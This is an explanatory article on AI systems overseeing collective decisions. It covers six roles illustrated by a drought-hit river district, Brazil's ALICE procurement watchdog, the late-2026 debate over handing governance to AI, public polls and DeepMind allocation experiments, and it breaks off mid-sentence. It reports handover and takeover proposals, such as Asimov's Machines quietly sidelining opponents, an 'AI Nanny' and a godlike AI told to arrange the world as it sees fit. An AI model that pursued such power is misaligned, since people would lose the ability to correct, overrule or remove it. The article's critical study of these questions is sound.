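# AI Systems Overseeing Collective Decisions and Democratic Human Control

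## Machine roles in collective decisions

A machine overseer is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a standing role in steering, checking or making collective decisions. The role can be small, as when a town council has a language model compare budget options, or it can extend to governing. Public bodies already use AI systems in the more limited roles. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (Panagopoulou, 2025) describes automated systems as playing a significant role in government decisions. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI helps governments allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems. The most extreme proposals are for machine guardianship, in which an AI system would rule because it supposedly knows the common good best, and the people it ruled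 would have no control over it.

The argument for giving machines such roles is that a modern state makes more decisions, on more data, than its officials can read. Panagopoulou finds it difficult to imagine managing that complexity without automated processes. The objection is that people have to live under these decisions, and they may be unable to question, correct or remove a system that works faster than they do and has more information. The weight of either argument depends on what the system is allowed to do, since a program that drafts a memo raises different problems from one that shuts off a farm's water.

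### Basic terms

A collective decision is made for a group and binds all its members, including those who disagreed. Tax rates and fishing quotas are examples. Because members who disagreed cannot opt out, they can fairly ask why they should comply.

Authority is the right to make decisions that others have a duty to follow. It differs from knowledge, since a doctor may know best what treatment a patient needs and still have no right to impose it. It also differs from force, which can make people obey without creating a duty to do so.

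Legitimacy is the right to rule. Survey researchers usually measure perceived legitimacy instead, which is people's belief that a decision was rightly made. Either can exist without the other. A popular ruler may have no right to the office, and half the public may distrust the result of a fair vote.

Deliberation is an exchange of reasons among people who may change their minds before deciding, whereas voting counts the views they already hold. According to Pournaras and colleagues, deliberative democracy rests on the idea that good decisions come from public debate itself as well as from adding up preferences.

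Democratic control exists when the members of a group, as equals, can choose who decides for them, set the terms, and later correct the decisions or remove the decision-maker. Elections are the best-known means, but courts, audit offices and a free press also provide some of this control. It has to work in practice. A council that can legally dismiss its only engineer, but can't run the waterworks without them, has less control than it does by law.

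### Two meanings of "AI oversight"

In most law and policy, "AI oversight" means people overseeing a machine, as when an engineer tests a model before release or a clerk reviews an automated refusal of benefits. The phrase can also mean a machine overseeing people, as when software checks whether officials followed the purchasing rules or whether a council's plan stays within a legal limit. People must also oversee the software that does this checking.

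Brazil's Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), which audits the federal executive from within, runs a program called ALICE that screens public purchases for irregularities. It also audits how federal bodies govern their use of AI. *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial* (Nogueira, 2026) reports that an audit the CGU published in November 2026 found the rules weak and fragmented. Ten days later the agency adopted a policy for its own AI systems. *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the policy requires human supervision and gives systems already in use or under development 180 days to comply.

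### A river district in drought

Suppose a river district normally takes 100 million cubic metres of water a year. Farms get 60 million, the city 25 million and a protected wetland 15 million. A drought forces the district to cut its use by 20 per cent, to 80 million. An elected district council has to decide how much each gives up, and its decision will also bind farmers who voted for the losing side.

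Equal cuts would leave 48 million for the farms, 20 million for the city and 12 million for the wetland. But suppose the city needs 22 million to keep households and hospitals supplied, and the wetland dries out permanently if it gets less than 14 million. Meeting both needs leaves the farms 44 million, a cut of 27 per cent, and some will go out of business.

Better measurement can make all these numbers more precise, but it cannot settle how much a bankrupt farm counts against a lost wetland. Pournaras and colleagues argue that no established science determines which goal a government should optimise, and they warn that data-driven methods give too much weight to whatever people can measure. In the district, that would probably favour crop revenue over the wetland, most of whose value has no price.

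### Six roles

A machine could take any of six roles in such a decision. From least to most formal power, they are:

| Role | What the system may do | Who can overrule it | What happens if someone switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Supply forecasts, options or a recommendation | The decision-makers, by ignoring it | They decide with less information |
| Mediator | Summarise views, draft common statements or run a discussion | The participants, by rejecting or rewriting its drafts | People run the discussion themselves |
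| Watchdog | Examine decisions or transactions and report irregularities | Whoever receives the report, by dismissing it | Decisions continue with fewer checks |
| Gatekeeper | Block a decision that fails a set test | Only a body that the rules name, such as a court | Either every decision goes through or none does, depending on the default |
| Decision-maker within a mandate | Make binding decisions within a set scope and term | An appeal body in single cases; the grantor, by withdrawing the mandate | The grantor has to decide again, and needs the staff and data to do it |
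| Guardian | Decide any matter, including the limits of its own authority | Nobody who has a right to | No other body has the authority to govern, and perhaps none has the skill |

As an adviser to the river district, the system forecasts the flow and works out how much crop loss, how many tanker deliveries and how much dry marsh would result from each way of dividing the water. It recommends 44 million for the farms, 22 million for the city and 14 million for the wetland. The council can vote for equal cuts instead the same evening. If the system is down, the council relies on its own hydrologist and the records of the last drought.

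Developers have built several AI systems to mediate the discussion before a vote. In a dispute over water cuts, for example, farmers, residents and conservation groups might send in several hundred comments. The system sorts and summarizes them, then drafts a statement that most of the groups might sign. Under its terms, farms would accept the deeper cut this year, and part of the money from city water bills would go into a fund for farms that lose a harvest. Anyone can object to the wording, and the council still votes. But the mediator has some influence that an adviser lacks, because its summary shapes what the groups learn about one another, and a complaint left out of it may never reach the other side.

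An AI watchdog checks whether water users keep to the shares the council has set. It compares meter readings and satellite images with pumping permits, and might report that a farm is irrigating at night beyond its limit. It can also report officials, for instance when the water office exempts a golf course without a council vote. An inspector then checks whether the report is right. Without the system, the inspector would find only the violations that one person can spot while driving around the district.

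When the system acts as a gatekeeper, the water office may not open the sluices until the system has certified the plan. The district's rules guarantee the wetland 14 million, so if the council votes for equal cuts that would leave it 12 million, the system blocks the plan. The council can then change its plan or, if the rules allow, override the block by a two-thirds vote. If the rules don't allow an override, the block is final, even though the district's voters may disagree with it. A breakdown in June is also more serious than it would be if the system were only an adviser. Depending on how the rules were drafted years earlier, either plans pass unchecked or nobody can allocate water in the middle of a drought.

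In the fifth role, the system makes the weekly decisions instead of the council. The council fixes the total at 80 million, guarantees the city 22 million and the wetland 14 million, and lets the system distribute the remaining 44 million over a year. In a heatwave, the system can move water from the farms to the city without a vote. A farmer can take a single decision to an appeal panel, and the council can end the arrangement by a simple majority. This makes it a revocable mandate, a grant of authority with a set scope and term that the grantor can withdraw in practice. If the council has let its hydrologist go and no longer holds the data, it is much less able to withdraw the mandate, even though it still has the right to.

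Besides the 44 million, a guardian would decide whether the drought justifies a cut at all, whether the district should go on farming, and what say the council should have in future. Residents could petition it, but it would not have to do what they asked. If the system failed after ten years, no institution would have the authority to set the shares, and the district might have nobody left who knew how.

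### ALICE, a watchdog for public purchasing

Brazil's government purchasing shows why officials would want machines to help monitor spending. Procurement accounts for about 10 per cent of the country's GDP and reached almost 20 per cent during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the OECD's *Robot Alice*. The CGU, Brazil's federal audit agency, has roughly 1,157 staff for audit work. They face some 500 new tender notices a day and 13,000 purchases a month, according to *ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, four auditors at the agency.

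The program's name is a Portuguese abbreviation of "analyser of tenders, contracts and calls for bids". It collects documents from the main federal purchasing sites and the official gazette and runs about 40 automated tests on them. Some tests search the text of a tender for wording that may restrict competition, such as a specification so detailed that it favours one supplier. Others check the firms involved against about 40 government databases, including registers of companies that the state has punished or suspended. Another compares the price with what public bodies have paid for similar items, allowing for quantity and location.

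ALICE then e-mails its findings to more than 900 users in 312 public bodies. For the most serious alerts, it also opens a task in the CGU's audit system. It has no formal power beyond this. Borges and colleagues stress that human auditors examine the case and confirm or reject the suspicion, and that the officials who run the tender decide whether to change or cancel it. The main gain is speed. An audit that starts from an alert can take as little as eight days, compared with an average of 400 for a conventional audit.

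According to CGU's annual report, the *Relatório de Gestão* (2026), ALICE raised significant alerts on about 10 per cent of the purchases it examined in 2025 and supported 317 preventive audits of purchases worth more than 35 billion reais (R$) in total. Other figures in the report are inconsistent. The stated total of purchases examined is 193,435, but its two component groups add up to 284,279, and the accompanying percentages fit only the larger number. The financial benefit is R$2.98 billion in the minister's foreword but R$2.98 million in the chapter on audits, so neither figure is a safe basis for judging whether the tool saves more than it costs.

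An alert is also far from proof of wrongdoing. The internal auditors of Brazil's defence ministry received 127 ALICE reports in 2025, of which 29 contained an alert. They judged one alert well founded and 28 unfounded, according to the Ministério da Defesa's *Relatório de Consultoria* (2026). An annex, the *Matriz de Evidências*, describes one false alarm, in which ALICE flagged a registration requirement in a tender. The buyer would ask for the registration only after contracting, and the requirement had not disadvantaged any bidder.

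Twenty-nine alerts in one ministry are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole government, but the auditors there concluded that ALICE substantially expands their capacity for monitoring. A missed fraud may do far more harm than a false alarm, which takes the auditors some hours of reading, but a count of alerts doesn't include the frauds that ALICE missed.

Borges and colleagues report that the CGU temporarily shut down ALICE in 2016 because of technical and organisational limitations. During such a pause, purchases can still proceed, but without ALICE's checks. The agency also switches off individual tests that perform badly, which has reduced false alarms and raised users' confidence in the remaining tests.

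ALICE now also advises the officials whose tenders it screens. The CGU has finished building the program into the federal purchasing site, where it warns officials of risks before any irregularity occurs, according to the agency's *Relatório de Monitoramento* (2026).

### Formal power and actual influence

ALICE cannot block a purchase, but it can affect many of them. An official who sees a warning on the screen may rewrite the tender before any auditor hears of it. A purchase that passes every test is unlikely to get a closer look, because there are so few auditors for 13,000 purchases a month. Whoever chooses the tests therefore partly chooses what the CGU will audit. At the defence ministry, the auditors reviewed the alerts and dismissed nearly all of them, so the program's findings changed little there.

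The gap between formal and actual power can be much wider in the river district. Suppose the council receives the adviser's recommended split at noon, has to vote by evening and has no forecast of its own. It adopts the split unchanged, and does the same in every drought for twenty years. A neighbouring district has a gatekeeper that can veto only plans that leave the wetland less than 5 million, which nobody has ever proposed. The gatekeeper has more formal power than the adviser, but it is the adviser that in practice decides how its district's water is divided.

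A veto can also affect decisions without appearing in the minutes. A council that expects the system to reject 12 million for the wetland will not propose it, so a gatekeeper that has never blocked anything may still have shaped every plan. Official titles are even less informative about a system's role than the minutes. Albania's government named an AI system, Diella, a minister in 2025, but the title alone doesn't show which of the six roles Diella fills.

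A council that has accepted the machine's recommended split for many years may still be making the decision itself, if it checked the split each time and found it sound. To distinguish deference from agreement, we would need to know whether members had the time and an independent forecast to check the split, and what they did in a year when they thought it was wrong.

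## Proposals to put AI systems in charge

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that only give advice end up running the world. In 2052 four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, calculate how much each industry should produce and how many people it should employ, though managers may ignore the results. Then small faults appear: a canal falls behind schedule, a mercury mine produces too little and a steel company produces too much. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines.

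The robot psychologist Susan Calvin has another explanation. The Machines know that managers from this society disobey them, so they allow for the disobedience and arrange small losses that deprive those managers of their influence. Their rule against harming a human being has widened into a rule against harming humanity, and they expect humanity to suffer if it loses them. When Byerley objects that people no longer have a say in their own future, Calvin replies that they never had one, because economic and social forces they did not understand had always determined it.

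Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, wanted to keep the programmers of a powerful AI from imposing their opinions on everyone else. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a system that would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where those wishes agreed. If the farmers and city residents of the river district would still disagree about the wetland after learning everything about it and discussing it for years, the system would leave the matter alone. But when it did act, it would rely on a prediction of people's wishes without asking them. Residents who objected could not simply vote to overrule it, because the prediction already allows for people being mistaken about what they want.

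The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian, a global "AI Nanny", in a 2012 article asking whether humanity should build one. The system would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from developing dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, until people understood how to do so safely. It would also work to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. Goertzel wanted the system to be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI, not to a human government.

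### Handover and successionism

By late 2026, people who build and study AI were debating such proposals as practical plans. In October, the essayist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against Against Handover*. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, the essay separates two ideas that critics often treat as one. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as the rulers of the Earth, even at humanity's expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but believe that AI systems aligned with those interests might serve them best if they were in control. Alexander finds this second view plausible.

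Some people hold the first view. The journalist Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, describes successionists as people who think AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and that it would be wrong even to align it with human values. Torres (2026) quotes this definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* but objects that the label covers too few people. Many who reject the label still want "posthumans", such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers, to replace the biological species.

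Alexander distinguishes successionists from supporters of handover by what they intend when they put an AI in charge. Both could approve the same transfer of power for opposite reasons. If the supporters of handover had misjudged the AI and it did not care about people, their good intentions would not protect anyone.

Alexander also argues that the state is a service provider and that machines may take over its work. This is easiest to accept for routine tasks such as reading water meters, where few residents of the river district mind whether a clerk or a computer does the work, provided the reading is right. But a farmer cannot opt out of the district's water shares the way a customer can usually leave a provider they dislike. Being able to vote for the council partly makes up for this lack of choice. An argument for automating the state's services therefore does not by itself justify automating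 the choice of who decides or what the services are for.

### Alexander's five arrangements

In the essay, Parekh outlines five arrangements as steps away from present human control: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four names refer to familiar political institutions, which differ in how much power they hold and how easily people can take it back.

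Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Kemalism, the doctrine of the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and each time allowed elections again within a few years. An AI modeled on this army would let politicians govern until they threatened the basic rules of the state. On most days it would do less than the gatekeeper that certifies the river district's plans, but no court or council could overrule it when it acted.

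President Claude takes its name from the AI model made by Anthropic. Presidents can have very different amounts of power. An AI president would hold a revocable mandate if voters could replace it after four years and a legislature could remove it sooner. Without those checks, it would be a guardian, even if it were called a president.

The name "Parliament of Angels" suggests several benevolent AI systems, none of which could decide alone. This arrangement would help if one system developed a fault, but much less if they all came from the same company or learned from similar data, because they might then share the fault and vote for the same mistake.

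Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a state that protects people against violence, theft and fraud and does little else. An AI night watchman would leave most decisions to people. But it would need more force than anyone it might have to stop, possibly including a government trying to switch it off. This may be why it appears next to God in the list despite its narrow task.

The fifth arrangement has no such limits. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) takes this to be Alexander's preferred arrangement and quotes the proposed instruction to a godlike AI, "please arrange the world as you see fit". People would first have to be satisfied that the system was fully aligned, and it would then choose its own direction and humanity's.

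God and the three older proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Scope | Number of systems | Source of the mandate | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Machines | The world economy | Four, one per region | Managers' habit of following their advice | In principle, but the Machines sideline opponents |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Whatever humanity's predicted wishes agree on | One | A prediction of what people would want | Only if the predicted wishes include reversing it |
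| AI Nanny | Security, dangerous technology, disease and scarcity | One | Its builders, with an inhibition against acts most people would oppose | It must step down within 200 years, in favour of another AI |
| God | Everything | One | The judgment of some people that the system is fully aligned | Only if the system allows it |

Only Goertzel's proposal sets an end date, and none of the four requires the people under the system to agree to it beforehand. Each relies on the machine's ability or goodness to justify its power. But the political scientist Robert Dahl, in arguing against guardianship in general, held that knowing best does not give anyone a right to rule.

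### Three replies to Alexander

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, objects mainly on the grounds of consent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would agree to one. She also doubts that anyone could be sure enough of an AI's benevolence to rely on it. That doubt matters most for Alexander's fifth arrangement, God, because people would test the AI only once, before the handover, and could not act on anything they learned later. Under the Kemalist AI, a human government would still exist to take back control if the AI misjudged a crisis.

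In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) denies that there is a single human will for an AI to follow. Zhou describes each person and each group as a coalition of competing wills, and argues that any permanent settlement among them creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. In Zhou's view, nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition that a machine could take over, and no single force deserves authority over all those wills. Zhou writes "I do not consent" in response to such a transfer of authority.

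Yudkowsky's proposal partly answers Zhou's argument, because the system is supposed to act only where people's improved wishes agree. If Zhou is right, those wishes may agree on very little, in which case the system would do almost nothing. People could still find it hard to live with, because it would need enough power to carry out any agreement it found, and they would depend on it to recognise where agreement stopped. Zhou's argument has less force against a machine with a narrow task. People who disagree about nearly everything can still accept an automatic flood barrier, especially if they can shut it down.

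In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes widely read commentary on AI, opposes handover but argues that each alternative either involves something worse or would soon collapse. The only exception Mowshowitz knows of is not building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mowshowitz sums up the position of most AI companies as "The Plan is No Plan", because they know that handover is unwelcome but have nothing better to offer and hope that someone will work it out later.

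The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes one alternative, in which people stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but points out that it requires a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

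Competition makes such plans unstable. Suppose two companies both require people to approve their AI systems' research decisions, and one drops the rule. It works faster, and the other has to follow or fall behind. Staff at both companies can lose control of the research even if neither company believes in handing control to AI. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, an OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon observes that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals.

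This makes Mowshowitz's argument as much a case against building such systems as one about who should control them. The argument also depends on superintelligence arriving before anyone finds a workable limit on the race. If governments could agree on a limit and check that companies kept to it, Barak's plan would look much less fragile.

### How many people in AI support handover

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the handover view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them, according to Parekh. The figure is one writer's impression from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, and she did not survey a defined group. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the figure without restricting it to people outside the companies.

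"Some version" also covers people who dislike the idea. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who called rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. The employee's greatest fear was that everyone might die. Others Teslo has met regard handover as one of the better outcomes. Anyone counting support would need to separate people who want a handover from those who only expect one.

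Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, makes the same distinction. In an October lecture at Harvard, Ball described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. Ball said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged the audience to reject the consensus. The published lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), includes a note that the views are Ball's and not necessarily OpenAI's. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, denies that the consensus exists, as Mowshowitz reports.

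### Anthropic's constitution and Amodei's disavowal

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct the company wants the model to have. The January 2026 version says that Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows, but it treats granting them high-stakes power that people could not take back as a much larger step. Anthropic calls for extreme caution about such grants and wants to avoid making them now wherever possible. The constitution warns that people might make them unwisely or by accident. It also asks Claude to refuse power it should not have and to cooperate with mechanisms for overseeing and revoking its power.

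The document clearly opposes an irrevocable handover at present, but the words "now" and "wherever possible" leave later decisions open. The document also cannot bind anyone outside Anthropic, so a government could still give another company's model powers it could not take back.

The public dispute over what Anthropic's leaders want began on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The article also described an old company slide, revealed in litigation, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's chief executive, Dario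 Amodei, had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He added that the case against autocracy applies in full to government by AI, and that handing governance to AI is a bad idea (凤凰网科技, 2026, *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏*).

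According to the same Chinese report, Amodei does want AI to do particular tasks with less and less help, such as driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software from start to finish. He distinguishes this from giving up human will as a whole. He says recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, may need limits. Earlier in November, Anthropic said it would be unsafe for Claude to build the next leading model on its own without real human supervision and understanding. Claude was already writing over 90 per cent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

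Several writers found the disavowal unconvincing or incomplete. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. Mills had listed several:

- In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".
- In a CBS discussion the same month he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
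- In November 2024 he said that AI systems could come to lead scientific research and give orders to the humans working on it.
- His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) suggests, as one possible future economy, that AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, with a judgment that could derive from human values.

Mills also reported his view that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

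Williams argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. One of these leaders may be the co-founder Tom Brown, who expects a "handoff", according to Parekh. Mowshowitz disagrees about Amodei and finds the disavowal consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence that Mowshowitz found was the slide from 2023, and he doubts that the company fully approved it or that it expressed Amodei's own view.

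Most of the remarks Mills collected are consistent with the disavowal. A hospital can let an AI set the dose of a drug while the law still decides who answers for the hospital and whether it may keep using the system. The AI then decides within a mandate, provided someone can withdraw that mandate in practice. Autonomous weapons are harder to reconcile with the disavowal, because a state may find it difficult to recall a weapon that acts faster than its officers. The passage on the economy comes closest to handover, since a system that decides what people receive for their efforts does much of a government's work, but Amodei offered it as a possibility and did not recommend it. The record therefore shows that he has considered giving AI a great deal of authority, but it is only weak evidence that he secretly wants AI to rule.

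In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that building machines to replace people is itself incompatible with democratic control of AI, because nobody voted for it. This objection would hold even if Amodei's disavowal were sincere, and it applies to every company trying to build such systems, including those that criticise Anthropic.

### What OpenAI and Meta say

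Rival companies have presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that people should have agency over the future. Amodei dismissed such statements as commercial and political posturing. He said the companies differ little in how their products automate more and more tasks.

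On 30 November OpenAI set out its position in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It states that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and gives this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes the two principles the statement proposes. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence outstrips people, and the second is that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability.

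OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, but a good score is little evidence of whether a council could still overrule the system or do without it. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, reads the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because a rule that stopped development until a company had proved its safeguards would be a real constraint. But a limit that can evolve constrains a company only if someone outside the company decides when to move it.

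Despite the companies' quarrel, Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's statement both say that people should keep control, and both companies continue to build systems that do more of the work. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, wants governments to receive reports on how much of their AI development the companies have already automated. The extent of automation is easier to check than a company's intentions, and the reports would show whether control was passing to machines even if all of a company's leaders opposed handover.

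### What the public wants

In late 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

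Some of the remaining 41 per cent may have been unsure rather than in favour of AI rule. When the firm asked about a world without work, 65 per cent rejected it, 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent did not know. Answers to the question about major decisions also depend on what people count as major. Someone who says humans should make all major decisions may still accept a machine that moves water between farms for a year under a council's rules, if they do not consider that a major decision.

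The wording probably affected other answers too. One question described a carefree life in which AI did almost all the work and made almost all the decisions, and compared people to well-cared-for "pet dogs". *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports that two thirds of respondents rejected it, though some may have disliked the comparison more than the arrangement. Still, the poll described comfortable futures rather than disasters, so fear of extinction alone is unlikely to explain the results. Teslo concludes that people object to losing control even when everything else goes well.

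*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another American poll, from October 2026, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. A voter could oppose its development because of jobs or safety and have no view on whether a machine should ever govern.

In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to respondents' data. About half of the Europeans were in favour, while most Americans and a larger majority of Britons were against. The proposal would have kept some human members, so it was much more limited than government by superintelligence. Some of those in favour may also have been more interested in having fewer politicians than in giving an AI seats in parliament.

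## Whether better judgment gives a right to rule

The argument that a wise few should rule goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, in which guardians govern the city because long training has taught them what is good for it. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, calls this idea the major rival to democracy. Its supporters can accept that everyone's interests count equally and still say that experts would serve those interests better than voters do.

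Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some collective decisions are better than others by a standard that does not depend on how anyone made them.
2. A machine can find the better decisions more reliably than democratic procedures can.
3. The machine will act on what it finds for everyone's benefit.
4. Whoever meets conditions 2 and 3 has a right to decide.

If all four claims are true, the machine should govern. Anyone who rejects one of them need not accept that conclusion, so a person can think a machine forecasts well and still deny that it has the right to give orders.

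### Bad decisions from fair procedures

Suppose the river district's council holds a fair debate and then votes unanimously for a plan that leaves the hospital without water. The decision is bad even though the procedure was faultless. Some political theorists, known as pure proceduralists, disagree because they think only a fair procedure can make a decision good. The philosopher David Estlund replied in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a coin toss also treats everyone equally, so people who would rather vote must expect voting to do better than chance at finding the right answer.

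The standard can be modest. Nearly everyone in the district agrees that the hospital must have water, and they can judge plans by that without sharing a theory of justice. But several plans would supply the hospital, and residents disagree about which is best because they disagree about what matters. The premise is therefore strong for disasters and weaker for ordinary politics. Many supporters of democracy also accept it, and defend elections partly because they think elections tend to produce good decisions.

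### Questions with checkable answers

AI systems now outperform experts on many questions whose answers someone can check. In mathematics they have solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and a computer can verify each step of a proof. The river district could test its forecasts in a similar way, by recording the machine's and the hydrologist's predictions of the August flow and comparing both with the gauge data in September. After some years it would know which to rely on, even if nobody on the council understood how the machine worked.

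The answers to most policy questions take longer to check. Whether a fund for ruined farms would keep young families in the district is a factual question, but the answer may take ten years, and nobody will see what would have happened without the fund. Dahl doubted that any group had the expertise to give definite answers to questions such as how best to care for the poor. He was writing about people, and a machine might do better. Researchers have tried to find out using small economies in which people play for real money.

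### An AI that designs rules for sharing money

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind put people in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them. Under equal shares, a coin in the fund earns the group 1.6 coins but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so each player does best by keeping their coins while others give.

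The researchers compared an AI's rule with three rules from political philosophy. Take a group with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins in which everyone contributes everything, so that the fund grows to 25.6:

- Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") pay each player 6.4, whatever they gave.
- The "libertarian" rule pays players 1.6 times their own contribution, so the rich player gets 16 and the others 3.2 each.
- The "liberal egalitarian" rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins that they gave. Here everyone gave all they had, so each gets 6.4. The rich player has lost 3.6 coins by contributing and has a reason to give less next time.

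To train the AI, the researchers recorded people playing and built neural networks that imitated how they contributed and voted. The AI then tried out rules on these virtual players and received a reward for each vote it won. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which they wanted for a last set of paid rounds. The AI's rule won 513 of 776 votes (66 per cent) against equal shares, 450 of 740 (61 per cent) against the libertarian rule and 951 of 1,744 (55 per cent) against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, it won 47 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, too close to half to show a preference.

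The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins. The researchers also trained 61 experienced players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Among 244 new players, 63 per cent preferred the AI to these human designers. The designers had given too little to poor players who contributed generously.

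This is good evidence that an AI can find a rule people like better than rules devised by other people. But the players' votes defined success, so the experiment shows an AI serving a democratic procedure rather than outdoing one. Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government" and that elected people should keep control of implementing policies. They also warn that a system trained to win majorities could neglect minorities.

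A second AI in the same study shows how wrong assumptions about human behaviour can lead to a bad policy. The researchers trained it in the same way, but on virtual players who maximised their own earnings. In unequal groups it paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, including the poorer players. Overall, 57 per cent of participants preferred the AI that had learned from human behaviour.

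### An AI that manages a shared pool

In a later experiment the AI made the allocations itself, a role closer to running the river district's water. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave four players access to a pool that could hold 200 units. Each round, a manager handed out units, and players kept some and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, and an empty pool ended the game. The researchers trained the AI manager to maximise what all the players together took home over 40 rounds. They then compared it with three fixed rules, using 40 groups for each:

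| Manager's rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Whether all four players were still active | Inequality of earnings (0 is complete equality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts for everyone | 5% | Yes, in every game that lasted | About 0.1 |
| Half equal, half in proportion to what players returned | 30% | Yes, in every game that lasted | About 0.1 |
| In proportion to what players returned | 60% | Never | Just under 0.4 |
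| AI manager | 65% | In more than half of the games that lasted | Just over 0.2 |

When every player received the same amount, players could keep everything without penalty, and the pool usually collapsed. Earnings were equal mainly because everyone earned so little. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so could never return anything again. The AI manager also cut off players who kept everything, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and more equal when it was full. Players' total earnings were about two and a half times those under the proportional rule.

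The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. If the pool holds R units, each player receives

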